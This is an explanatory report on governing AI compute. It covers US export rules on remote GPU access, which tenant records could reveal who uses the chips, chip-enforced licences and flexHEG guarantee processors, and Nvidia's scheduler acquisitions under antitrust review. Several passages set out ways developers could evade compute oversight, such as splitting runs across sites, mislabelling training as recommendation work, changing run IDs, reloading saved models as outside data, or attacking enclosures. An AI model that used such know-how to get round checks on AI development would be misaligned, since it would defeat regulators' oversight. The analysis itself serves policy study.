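According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence when it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The rule applies wherever the data centre is.

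"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or fewer of a more powerful chip. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the main threshold in the EU's AI Act. The American rule therefore applies to customers much smaller than a leading AI developer.

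Suppose a neocloud in Johor has 4,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a company registered in Singapore, whose parent is in Shenzhen. All 4,000 chips could pass a location check every day, but the rented chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is over the threshold.

Checking the buyer at the time of sale is not enough, because the tenant can also change later. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even when the company that holds the chips played no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

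The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly. Like Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds, this exemption depends on the customer's nationality, so a chip in an American company's Malaysian data centre may face fewer checks than the same chip in a non-American company's data centre nearby.

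### The records that could identify the user

To apply the rule, an auditor has to find out who rents the chips, who owns that company, and how many chips it can use at once. Several organisations hold parts of the answer:

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | Does Nvidia receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contracts and bills | The customer's legal name, the number of chips and the dates | The operator, or a reseller | Only for services it sells itself |
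| Company ownership records | Headquarters and ultimate parent | The customer and company registries | Not through its cluster software |
| Slurm job records | Accounts, users, servers and times | Whoever runs that copy of Slurm | No |
| Run:ai job records | Workload names, users' email addresses and chip readings | Nvidia for the hosted version, otherwise the operator | Only for the hosted version |
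| Fleet Intelligence records | Chip identities, enrolled locations and activity | Nvidia and the operator | Yes |

The contract is the best place to start. In the Johor example, it would show that a Singapore company had rented 1,000 GPUs, and the auditor would then have to trace that company's owners. Nothing inside the cluster would reveal its parent company in Shenzhen. An employee's email address or login location might hint at it, but Chinese and Singaporean companies can each employ people in the other country.

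Scheduler records are useful when contracts are vague or out of date. If several customers share a cluster, Slurm's records can show which accounts used which servers and when. The threshold is based on computing capacity, so the auditor needs to know the largest number of chips a customer could use at one time, not the customer's total chip-hours. A customer with 800 H100s would exceed 12 million TPP, but one with 700 would stay below it even after using them for a year.

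Job records can understate how much computing power a customer had available, because a customer may rent 1,000 chips and keep only 600 busy. The operator may also lack access to these records. If a customer runs its own copy of Slurm and resells computing time, the operator sees only one customer, though several may be using the chips, and the reseller holds the records that identify them.

#### Several sites and exempt workloads

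A tenant might also spread its work across data centres. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" sites, meaning facilities that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. Suppose a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected neoclouds. Each site would be below the threshold. If the company connected the sites for one training run, they might count as linked, but each operator would see only its own part. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS totals computing power.

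Stan reports that the BIS rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A tenant could claim to be training a system to suggest videos while actually training a language model. The job name would not show which one it was training, and a classifier that only separates training from other work might not either, since recommendation systems are also trained.

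#### Who has to check

The Commerce Department expects companies to do much of this checking themselves. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. A January 2026 rule on licences for chip exports to China already required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register.

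This division of work makes sense because the operator signs the contract and can ask a tenant for ownership documents. But the operator also earns money from the tenant, so BIS would want to compare the operator's customer list with records from another source, such as the tenant's bank, a company registry or the chipmaker.

#### What Nvidia could contribute

Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rule worldwide and supports a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis. However, Fleet Intelligence can show at most that a particular GPU is in Johor and has been busy for a month; it cannot show which tenant was using it.

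Nvidia could fill that gap by adding a field to Slurm and Run:ai for a customer's legal identity and the country of its ultimate parent, then matching the servers in each job to the chip identities in Fleet Intelligence. The software could add up each customer's TPP and warn the operator when the total approached 12 million.

The warning would be only as reliable as the ownership details the operator entered. It would also miss customers who ran their own scheduler on rented machines. So the system would mainly help honest operators avoid mistakes and give an auditor a convenient list to check against contracts. Many neoclouds would resist also sending the list to Nvidia, because it would show their supplier who their customers were.

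Nvidia might not want the list either. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. If Nvidia learned that a neocloud rented most of its chips to a Chinese company, it would struggle to claim it didn't know when it sold the neocloud more chips. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence, but a company that never built the reporting system could say that it had left the checks to its customers.

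### Oversight through sales terms

Nvidia required one group of customers to use Fleet Intelligence about six months after releasing it. The Chip Security Act had existed in some form since May 2025 but still wasn't law in December 2026. A chipmaker can move faster than Congress because it only has to change its terms of sale. Those terms can also apply to a company in Malaysia that American officials would struggle to inspect without the local government's help.

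Speed is a good reason for a regulator to use the chipmaker's tool, but not to let the chipmaker decide who must use it. Nvidia chose to start with foreign neoclouds and leave out its largest American customers. It could extend the requirement to every buyer next year, or drop it once political pressure eases. Rudometkin supports more safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region", since carefully vetted customers in Malaysia now face another layer of checks. BIS could apply the same standard to all exported chips, which would close some of the gaps and address part of that concern.

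The regulator also needs to hear about failures. Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips for BIS audits, but does not promise in its announcement to tell BIS when a chip stops responding. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still failed to confirm that nobody had diverted a chip. The government could then investigate a missing chip rather than leave the matter to Nvidia and its customer.

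A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's terms can also buy from another chipmaker. If AMD sold similar chips without a location requirement, Nvidia would lose honest customers who wanted less paperwork and some who had something to hide. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to keep its checks light, unless the law required the same checks from its rivals.

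## Limits and licences enforced by the chip itself

If a chip fails a location check, a regulator can investigate, but the chip keeps working in the meantime. Some researchers want chips that slow down or stop by themselves when an operator lacks permission or breaks a rule. They have proposed three main designs:

| Design | Input | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage licence | A signed message that grants a certain amount of computation | Is the signature valid, and is any of the allowance left? | The chip runs at full speed, or it slows down or stops |
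| Interconnect limit | A list of chips that may exchange data quickly | Is the other chip on the list? | A fast connection, or a very slow one |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) | The data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip, and the current rules | Does the work comply with the rules? | A signed certificate, or a blocked operation |

### Licences that run out

A regulator can't rely on sending a chip an "off" signal, because whoever has the chip can disconnect it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission:

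1. The chip generates a random number, and the operator forwards it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops doing some essential task, such as addition or routing data.

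The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An operator can't reuse an old licence, because each one matches a single random number.

An attacker might bypass one such circuit, so Petrie would put thousands of them on each chip, each controlling a small but necessary part of the chip's work. One circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because protection against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage also takes up space.

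This design needs a new chip, but an earlier version that Petrie proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) needs only new firmware. The chip would store several signed licences in its memory and use them in order, rejecting any numbered no higher than the last one used. It would measure its work in clock cycles, which every AI chip can count. Petrie now warns that a skilled physical attack on a single component could defeat the firmware version.

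*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity when they lack a valid licence. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways to slow an Nvidia A100 by restricting its on-chip memory. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared memory, slowed the processing of prompts but barely affected the writing of answers. Adding delay to the cache slowed the writing of answers but barely affected the processing of prompts, so a regulator who wanted to slow both would need both restrictions. The simulations covered inference, and the effect on training could differ.

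A smuggler who diverts chips just after a three-month licence is renewed can use them for almost three months. Shorter licences reduce that time but create more work for honest operators, and a network failure could stop their chips. Petrie suggests that licences last several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

### Limits on fast connections

An interconnect limit leaves each chip at full speed but makes it hard to combine many chips for one training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text for users but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

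Suppose several such groups tried to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B together. At two bytes for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, one full update would be 810 GB. If each group's outside link carried 1 GB per second, sending the update would take 13.5 minutes. Training normally exchanges updates at every step, so these delays would make it impractically slow.

But developers have found ways to exchange updates less often. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a training run across distant sites that synchronised every 38 minutes. That schedule would leave time for a 13.5-minute transfer, but at 1 MB per second the same transfer would take more than nine days. A 1 MB per second link could still carry the text of 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, but it would be too slow for video or for loading a new model. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would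 prevent frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

Inspectors could help enforce a limit in the cables and switches outside the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the data centre. A limit built into the chip would be harder to undo, but nobody has made such a chip.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

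Licences and interconnect limits enforce simple rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that can enforce more complicated rules and accept new ones later. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

David Dalrymple, one of its contributors, originally imagined chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, without any authority needing to know where a chip was or who owned it. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't achieve this. A chip can't detect malicious intent in a calculation, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test them. Inspectors would also need to check for tampering, so someone would have to keep a list of the chips' owners and locations. The revised proposal therefore lets the same hardware either enforce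 rules or produce evidence for a regulator.

#### The guarantee processor

Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would have a separate guarantee processor. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a part that this processor controls. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster the most promising place for that part. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so that outsiders could check it against processors picked at random from the factory.

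The processor would check a developer's description of its work by repeating a small random part of the calculation. It could also keep a count of the FLOP behind each model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. To avoid counting A's work twice, each message would list every chip that contributed and how much it did, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, this list would be about 30 MB.

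A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a partly trained model and reloading it as "outside data", which would reset the count to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor approve large files or that the hardware delay them. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

#### The enclosure and tamper response

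A sealed enclosure would protect both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. A simple version that only showed inspectors that someone had opened it would be enough to verify past work, since a cheat would risk getting caught. To guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure would have to detect an attack and disable the chip before the attacker could remove the rules.

One way to detect an attack is to run a fine conducting mesh through the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties, which would change if someone cut or drilled through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. If the system detected an attack, it would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage from capacitors, or permanently change thousands of tiny switches inside it. Capacitors could be added to existing equipment, but the switches would have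 to be part of the chip's original design. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Cooling and repairs make the enclosure hard to build. A B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed walls. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure would be easier, but then one broken part could force the operator to open it. Petrie and Aarne say that states could probably break even the best existing enclosures, though they don't know what it would cost per chip.

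#### Who has to agree to new rules

The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the approved parties had signed it. In the simplest international version, which Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the approvers would be major states or groups of states, and all of them would have to sign. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so operators couldn't avoid a new rule by refusing to install it.

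If the approvers couldn't agree, every chip would stop at the end of the three months. One approver could exploit this, particularly if it had secretly found a way to free its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. But with three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold an extension from the third. Allowing a single approver to extend the rules would remove that threat, but an approver could agree to a stricter rule in public and quietly extend the old one for its own data centres. Under each version, someone could block or evade the rules, so the states involved would have to choose which risk they preferred.

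#### Time and cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add these features to all leading chip designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the process would finish between about September 2030 and the end of 2034.

Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne outline a project for an outside group that would cost $10 million to $100 million. It could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing servers. Their estimates for its components add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still classified flexHEG as needing research and development.

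### How ready the technology is

Some of these ideas date from January 2024. The think tank CNAS discussed limiting connections outside an approved group of chips to under 1 GB per second, which the US government had raised in a request for comments. RAND, another think tank, proposed cutting a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Those reports helped start the debate, and Ansari's taxonomy gives a more recent assessment. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to use:

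| Rating | Enforcement mechanisms | Other examples | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Refusing cloud access, export controls, legal reporting thresholds | Billing records, physical inspections | Companies or governments already do these things, or face no technical obstacle |
| Near-term | Network limits outside the chip, fuller controls on chip production | Timed location checks, chip registries | They need engineering or coordination but no fundamental research |
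| Requires research and development | Off-switches, remote slowing, licences enforced in hardware | Secure FLOP counters, flexHEG certificates | They are plausible, but no working prototype meets the necessary security standard |
| Speculative | Network limits inside the chip | Several parties jointly approving each training run | They exist mainly as concepts |

Ansari thinks slowing chips remotely would be technically possible after more research but is politically speculative, because many countries would reject chips that a foreign authority could disable.

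Parts of Ansari's assessment may be too cautious. Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not support jobs that run on several GPUs, but Yin and Wang tested it on eight. Ansari also found no systematic tests of disguised training, but Rahman and Tajdari have since carried them out. Neither result changes the ratings for enforcement, because an off-switch has to withstand an attacker who owns the chip.

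How secure the mechanism has to be depends on the attacker. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for software flaws, and better-funded groups to measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States could edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, so the greater danger is that a state compromises the design or the factory. Ansari concludes that a mechanism can be useful without being unbreakable, but it should cost companies more to defeat than to obey, and it should leave evidence if a state attacks it.

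### What the scheduler could do

A scheduler could make any of these systems easier to use. Before starting a job, it could check whether the chips had enough allowance left, request another licence if they didn't, and refuse the job if the authoriser said no. It could also divide an allowance among users. A university with a licence for 500,000 chip-hours a month might give 300,000 to one laboratory and share the rest among the others.

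The scheduler could also deliver licences. Petrie assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences a day for each circuit, so a cluster of 4,096 chips would need about 8 million licences a day. Software would have to collect the random numbers and return the right licence to each circuit. This software wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because circuits would reject forged licences, so a dishonest operator could delay licences but couldn't create extra allowance.

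A rule that exists only in the scheduler is much weaker than one enforced by the chip, because an operator can remove it by replacing the scheduler. The difference is clearest for a single limit, such as a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without permission. A run on 4,096 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach that limit after about ten weeks.

The scheduler Slurm could add up the chip-hours of all jobs with the same run ID and refuse further jobs with that ID once the total reaches about 7 million H100-hours. A developer could avoid the limit by giving the second half of the run a new ID.

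Firmware on each chip could count clock cycles and stop the chip when its licence ran out. The regulator would have to decide how much computation to assume per cycle. If it assumed that the chips always ran at their peak rate, they would stop after about 28 days, when a run at 40% utilisation would have reached only 4×10²⁴ FLOP. If it allowed ten weeks, a developer who achieved 60% utilisation could reach 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Inference would also use up the chips' allowance, and a developer could move a half-finished model to a fresh set of chips.

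A FLOP limit in a guarantee processor is the only version that would apply to the model itself. The count would travel with the model, so moving the model to other chips wouldn't reset the total, and unrelated inference wouldn't add to it.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Likely way around it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | The operator | False labels or altered software | A software update |
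| Firmware | Whoever can sign the firmware | More chips, or a voltage attack while the chip checks its firmware | The chipmaker's help |
| Guarantee processor | The parties that approve updates | Disguising a saved model as outside data, or breaking the enclosure | Several years of development |

Combining firmware licences with audits could help a regulator sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authoriser issue the next licence only after auditors receive evidence that recent work followed the rules. Attested software on the server could supply the evidence, and the scheduler could help gather it. The firmware would then stop an operator's chips if the operator refused to provide evidence, but it couldn't check whether the evidence was complete.

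### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and users couldn't remove. It contrasted this with a phone's remote-wipe function, which is optional and controlled by the owner. When Nvidia announced the service that became Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches.

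Usage licences are open to Nvidia's objection. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use is effectively a remote off-switch, because the authority can refuse to renew the licence, even though nobody sends the chip an "off" signal. The objection is weaker against a guarantee processor that only issues certificates. Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which the owner, rather than an outsider, places chips under a rule that the owner can't cancel for a fixed time.

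China was concerned that the United States might already have such a switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Aarne and Petrie expect this kind of suspicion, and mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the hardware together, or that each supply a guarantee processor and the chip run only when the two agree. The second option would protect each side from a hidden weakness in the other's processor, but either side could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

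#### A single point of failure

Security researchers worry that one fault or one stolen key could affect a huge number of chips. Ma and Forzani call shutting down an entire chip a single point of failure and prefer to slow the chip gradually. Ansari makes the same criticism of the guarantee processor, because breaking that one component defeats every rule it enforces.

Petrie's thousands of circuits reduce this risk within a chip, but they all rely on the authoriser's keys. A thief could use those keys to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy could permanently disable every chip that depended on them. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but gives more people the power to stop the chips by refusing to sign.

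#### Civil liberties and sovereignty

Ansari cites warnings that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties, strengthen large companies and help oppressive governments. A government with the power to refuse licences to dangerous developers could also use it against newspapers or political opponents.

Aarne and Petrie would limit the system to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices. They also propose a minimum level of computing that no authority could take away, such as the ability to run any workload on a small enough cluster. The drawback is that nobody could force operators to fix a security flaw in that permanent exemption.

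In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) sees flexHEG as a way to expand access. Countries that can't train frontier models often rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes argues that restricting these models would push their users towards unsupervised systems, and that checks in hardware could make wide distribution safer. But Gomes treats civil liberties and the many older chips without such checks as unsolved problems. Gomes would also add an international institution and legal liability to the technical safeguards.

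### Deploying limits faster, and holding the update key

An integrated chipmaker could probably introduce a basic licence sooner than anyone else. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small control processors, some with full access to the chip's memory. Nvidia could write licensing firmware for them, sign it, and add a function to Slurm that requests and distributes licences. It also makes the ConnectX network cards that Petrie and Aarne consider a possible location for a guarantee processor. An outside group would need Nvidia's cooperation for most of this.

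Owning Slurm wouldn't speed up the design of a secure enclosure or the replacement of old chips. Operators could also refuse new firmware on chips they already own, unless they needed it for another reason, such as a security fix. Nvidia would find it easier to start with chips it hadn't yet sold.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, places authority in the key that signs licences. Its design separates the slow decision to grant a licence from the chip's constant checks, so the chip can work without contacting the licensing authority each time. But a regulator that held this key would still lack full control if only the chipmaker could sign firmware, because the chipmaker could release an update that ignored the regulator's licences or accepted licences the chipmaker had signed itself.

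If one company held both keys, it could give favoured customers long licences and make others renew every week. It could charge for each renewal, or drop the limit when a large buyer complained. Its home government could order it to cut off a foreign customer. If the company also trained AI models, it could exempt its own data centres and leave its rivals' chips restricted.

Requiring several independent parties to sign every firmware update would prevent the company from doing this alone, but would delay urgent security fixes. Petrie's design instead builds the licence check and its public key permanently into the chip, so the chipmaker couldn't weaken the check or fix a mistake in it after selling the chip.

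## Market concentration and its effect on oversight

An operator that dislikes one chipmaker's licences, location checks or scheduler can switch suppliers only if another company sells a good alternative. Regulators face the same problem when they ask Nvidia to change what its tools record. Competition in chips and cluster software therefore affects oversight as well as prices. European officials have already reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a scheduler developer, and their reasoning helps in judging its later purchase of another, SchedMD.

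### How owning a scheduler could weaken rivals

The simplest way for Nvidia to use Slurm against rivals is to support their chips late. Slurm gets a major version every six months, so if Nvidia's reviewers left AMD's code out of one version, official support for AMD's new chip would arrive six months later. AMD's customers could add the code to their own copies, but some would buy Nvidia's chips instead.

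Nvidia could also reserve the best new features for its own hardware by putting them in a separate program outside Slurm's licence. Addison Snell, who runs the consultancy Intersect360 Research, told Cherney and Nellis that people worry Nvidia will eventually make Slurm work better, or only, with its own parts.

Bundling means selling products together at a discount, and tying means refusing to sell one without the other. Slurm is free, so Nvidia would have to bundle its chips with paid support or other software. During the Run:ai review, the European Commission asked Nvidia's customers whether they got discounts for buying GPU software and hardware together, according to PYMNTS's *EU Probes Nvidia Over Alleged Bundling Practices Amid Run:ai Acquisition Scrutiny*.

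Nvidia could also learn of customers' plans early through its support work. It offers help with Slurm, from installation to customisation. A university that wanted to add 2,000 AMD GPUs might ask for advice months before ordering them. If the support team told Nvidia's sales team, the sales team could offer the university a discount on Nvidia's chips before it ordered. Cherney and Nellis report no accusation that this has happened.

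### Ability and incentive

Competition lawyers call such tactics foreclosure when they cut rivals off from customers or supplies. PYMNTS's *incentives to foreclose* sets out the European Commission's three-step test for mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain. The Commission asks whether the merged company could harm its rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and how much this would harm competition.

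Nvidia has some ability to harm rivals through Slurm, because its employees review outside code, though a rival can publish its own version.

Whether Nvidia would gain by refusing or delaying Slurm support for AMD chips depends much more on chip sales than on income from Slurm. At $30,000 each, an order for 10,000 GPUs is worth $300 million, more than 40% of the reported price of Run:ai. The risk of losing some support contracts would therefore do little to restrain Nvidia. It has more to lose if large customers stop trusting it, pay for a fork or complain to a competition authority. Those risks make an open refusal to support AMD unattractive. A short delay is more tempting, because outsiders would struggle to tell it from an ordinary backlog.

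### The European Commission's Run:ai decision

Run:ai's revenue was too small for the deal to need EU approval. But Italy's competition authority has "call-in" powers, which let it examine small deals that could harm competition. It used them, and on 30 September 2024 it asked the Commission to take over the case.

ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024) reports that the Commission agreed a month later and said the deal threatened to affect competition significantly. The Commission applies that test when it accepts a case from a member state, so its statement was a reason to investigate and not a final decision on the deal.

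Campaigners wanted the European Commission to fully investigate Nvidia's planned acquisition of Run:ai. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation, feared that Nvidia would shut rival chipmakers out of Run:ai's software and tie the software to its own chips. The Open Markets Institute made a similar case in *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*, and warned the Commission not to be misled by Nvidia's announcement of its plans for the software.

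The European Commission approved Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai in December without conditions. It found that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in the world market for data-centre GPUs, according to its press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete, so the Commission examined whether Nvidia could use one company's product to harm the other's rivals.

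It first considered whether Nvidia might make its GPUs work badly with other companies' orchestration software. It concluded that Nvidia would have "neither the technical ability nor the incentive" to do so, because tools that keep the two compatible were already in wide use. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this.

The Commission also considered whether Nvidia might make Run:ai's software work badly with rival GPUs. It found that Run:ai did not have a significant position in its market and that customers could choose similar products or build their own. AMD's customers also had little to lose, because Run:ai supported only Nvidia's GPUs when the deal closed, according to Notebookcheck.

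#### The dispute over jurisdiction

Although Nvidia won approval, it went to court to contest the Commission's right to review the deal. *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records that Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept Italy's request for that review. Under an earlier ruling on the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a country can refer a deal to the Commission only if its own authority has the power to review it, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

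At a hearing in March 2026, EU judges asked Nvidia why it had not challenged Italy's use of its merger call-in powers in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The case was still open in June. By then, nine EU countries had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Geoffrey Gray, an Irish official, warned that if Nvidia won, several national authorities might review the same deal at different times.

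A company can write widely used cluster software and still earn very little. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could find it harder to review purchases of such companies.

### Which of the Commission's reasons still hold

The argument about compatible GPUs is still fairly strong. Nvidia has decided to donate the program that makes its GPUs available to Kubernetes, and SkyPilot's scheduler can handle Nvidia's rack-sized systems. But the fault that Nvidia's engineers found on early Vera Rubin chips shows that access to new hardware also matters. Outside developers may have to start later than Nvidia, although they can make their software compatible.

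Slurm runs on more than half of the top 100 supercomputers, so the argument about Run:ai's weak market position doesn't apply to it. In December 2024, Slurm's developer, SchedMD, was still independent, so an operator that didn't want a scheduler from Nvidia could choose Slurm. Nvidia now owns both SchedMD and Run:ai.

Customers do still have alternatives, such as Huawei's Volcano, though few could build their own scheduler as Google and Meta have done.

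Nvidia's release of Run:ai's source code in October 2026 strengthens the case for the Commission's decision. AMD can now add support for its own GPUs without Nvidia's permission, though it would have to maintain that code itself if Nvidia refused to accept it. In a similar review of SchedMD, regulators would probably worry less about access to the code than about Slurm's popularity and Nvidia's head start with new chips.

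The Commission is also changing its approach. On 30 April 2026 it published draft guidelines that would cover all types of merger, and the law firm Weil (2026) expected a final version by the end of the year. One aim is to tighten the rules for purchases by dominant companies, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026). The draft keeps the three-step test but would let the Commission consider more kinds of harm, including harm to innovation and to competition between ecosystems of products. The Associazione Antitrust Italiana's *Response to the Commissions Public Consultation on the Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) warns that this could make harm easier to establish.

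### What has happened since the SchedMD purchase

Nvidia promised that Slurm would remain open source and that customers could keep using it on clusters with mixed hardware. The Stack reported that some users were immediately worried. CRN asked two companies that sell Nvidia's products about the deal. One thought it made sense because AI data centres are becoming harder to run, while the other was uneasy about Nvidia's record with an earlier software purchase.

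Four months later, five people told Cherney and Nellis that some Slurm users feared subtle favouritism. Three worked in the AI industry, two knew about supercomputer operations, and all five had used or developed systems with hardware from other companies. Several other experts had no immediate concerns but were watching Nvidia closely. Some users hoped that Nvidia's money would bring long-awaited improvements. The article mentions AMD and Intel as companies that might suffer, but quotes no complaint from either.

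These are predictions, and Slurm's releases are better evidence of what Nvidia has done. In March, SchedMD's *Slurm Versions 25.11.4 and 25.05.7 are now available* (2026) announced fixes to a plug-in for Nvidia's systems and to gpu/nrt, a plug-in for Amazon's AI chips. SchedMD's list of late changes to the May version includes a fix for Hewlett Packard Enterprise's network and doesn't name any GPU maker.

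None of this shows how Nvidia treats AMD, its closest rival in GPUs. Jacobsen described Slurm as "vendor-agnostic" in April but listed no projects specifically for AMD or Intel chips. That could mean neglect, or that the existing support needed no work.

AMD was due to release new chips in late 2026, which would allow the comparison that an engineer suggested to Cherney and Nellis. Slurm's code and change lists are public, so anyone can record when AMD and Nvidia each submitted code for new hardware, when Nvidia's team accepted it and when it reached users. The submission date matters, since Slurm might support an AMD chip late only because AMD submitted the code late.

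The nearest thing to evidence of past harm is still the disputed claim about Bright Computing's software. The public record on Slurm so far contains a purchase, a set of promises and releases that support some competitors' products, but no documented case of Nvidia using Slurm against a rival.

### Other competition inquiries

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since Joe Biden was president. The investigation covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it put pressure on chip buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Stan does not mention Slurm.

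Officials are also looking at two recent deals. In one, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, another AI chipmaker, and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review.

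In October, Reuters reported that officials were asking about Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. They want to know whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia promises to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia would then own both a major source of open models and the software that schedules them. According to Seyfferth (2026), the news outlet Semafor reported in November that three Justice Department cases, including the antitrust investigation, might involve Nvidia.

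France's competition authority said in July that its long-running investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. That case concerns the conditions China set when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox, so it doesn't directly involve schedulers.

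### What concentration does for regulators

A dominant supplier can save a regulator time. If most clusters used Nvidia's chips and software, the regulator could agree on a record format with one company and train its inspectors on one set of tools. Nvidia could also issue a single update to correct an error in that format, although operators would still have to install it.

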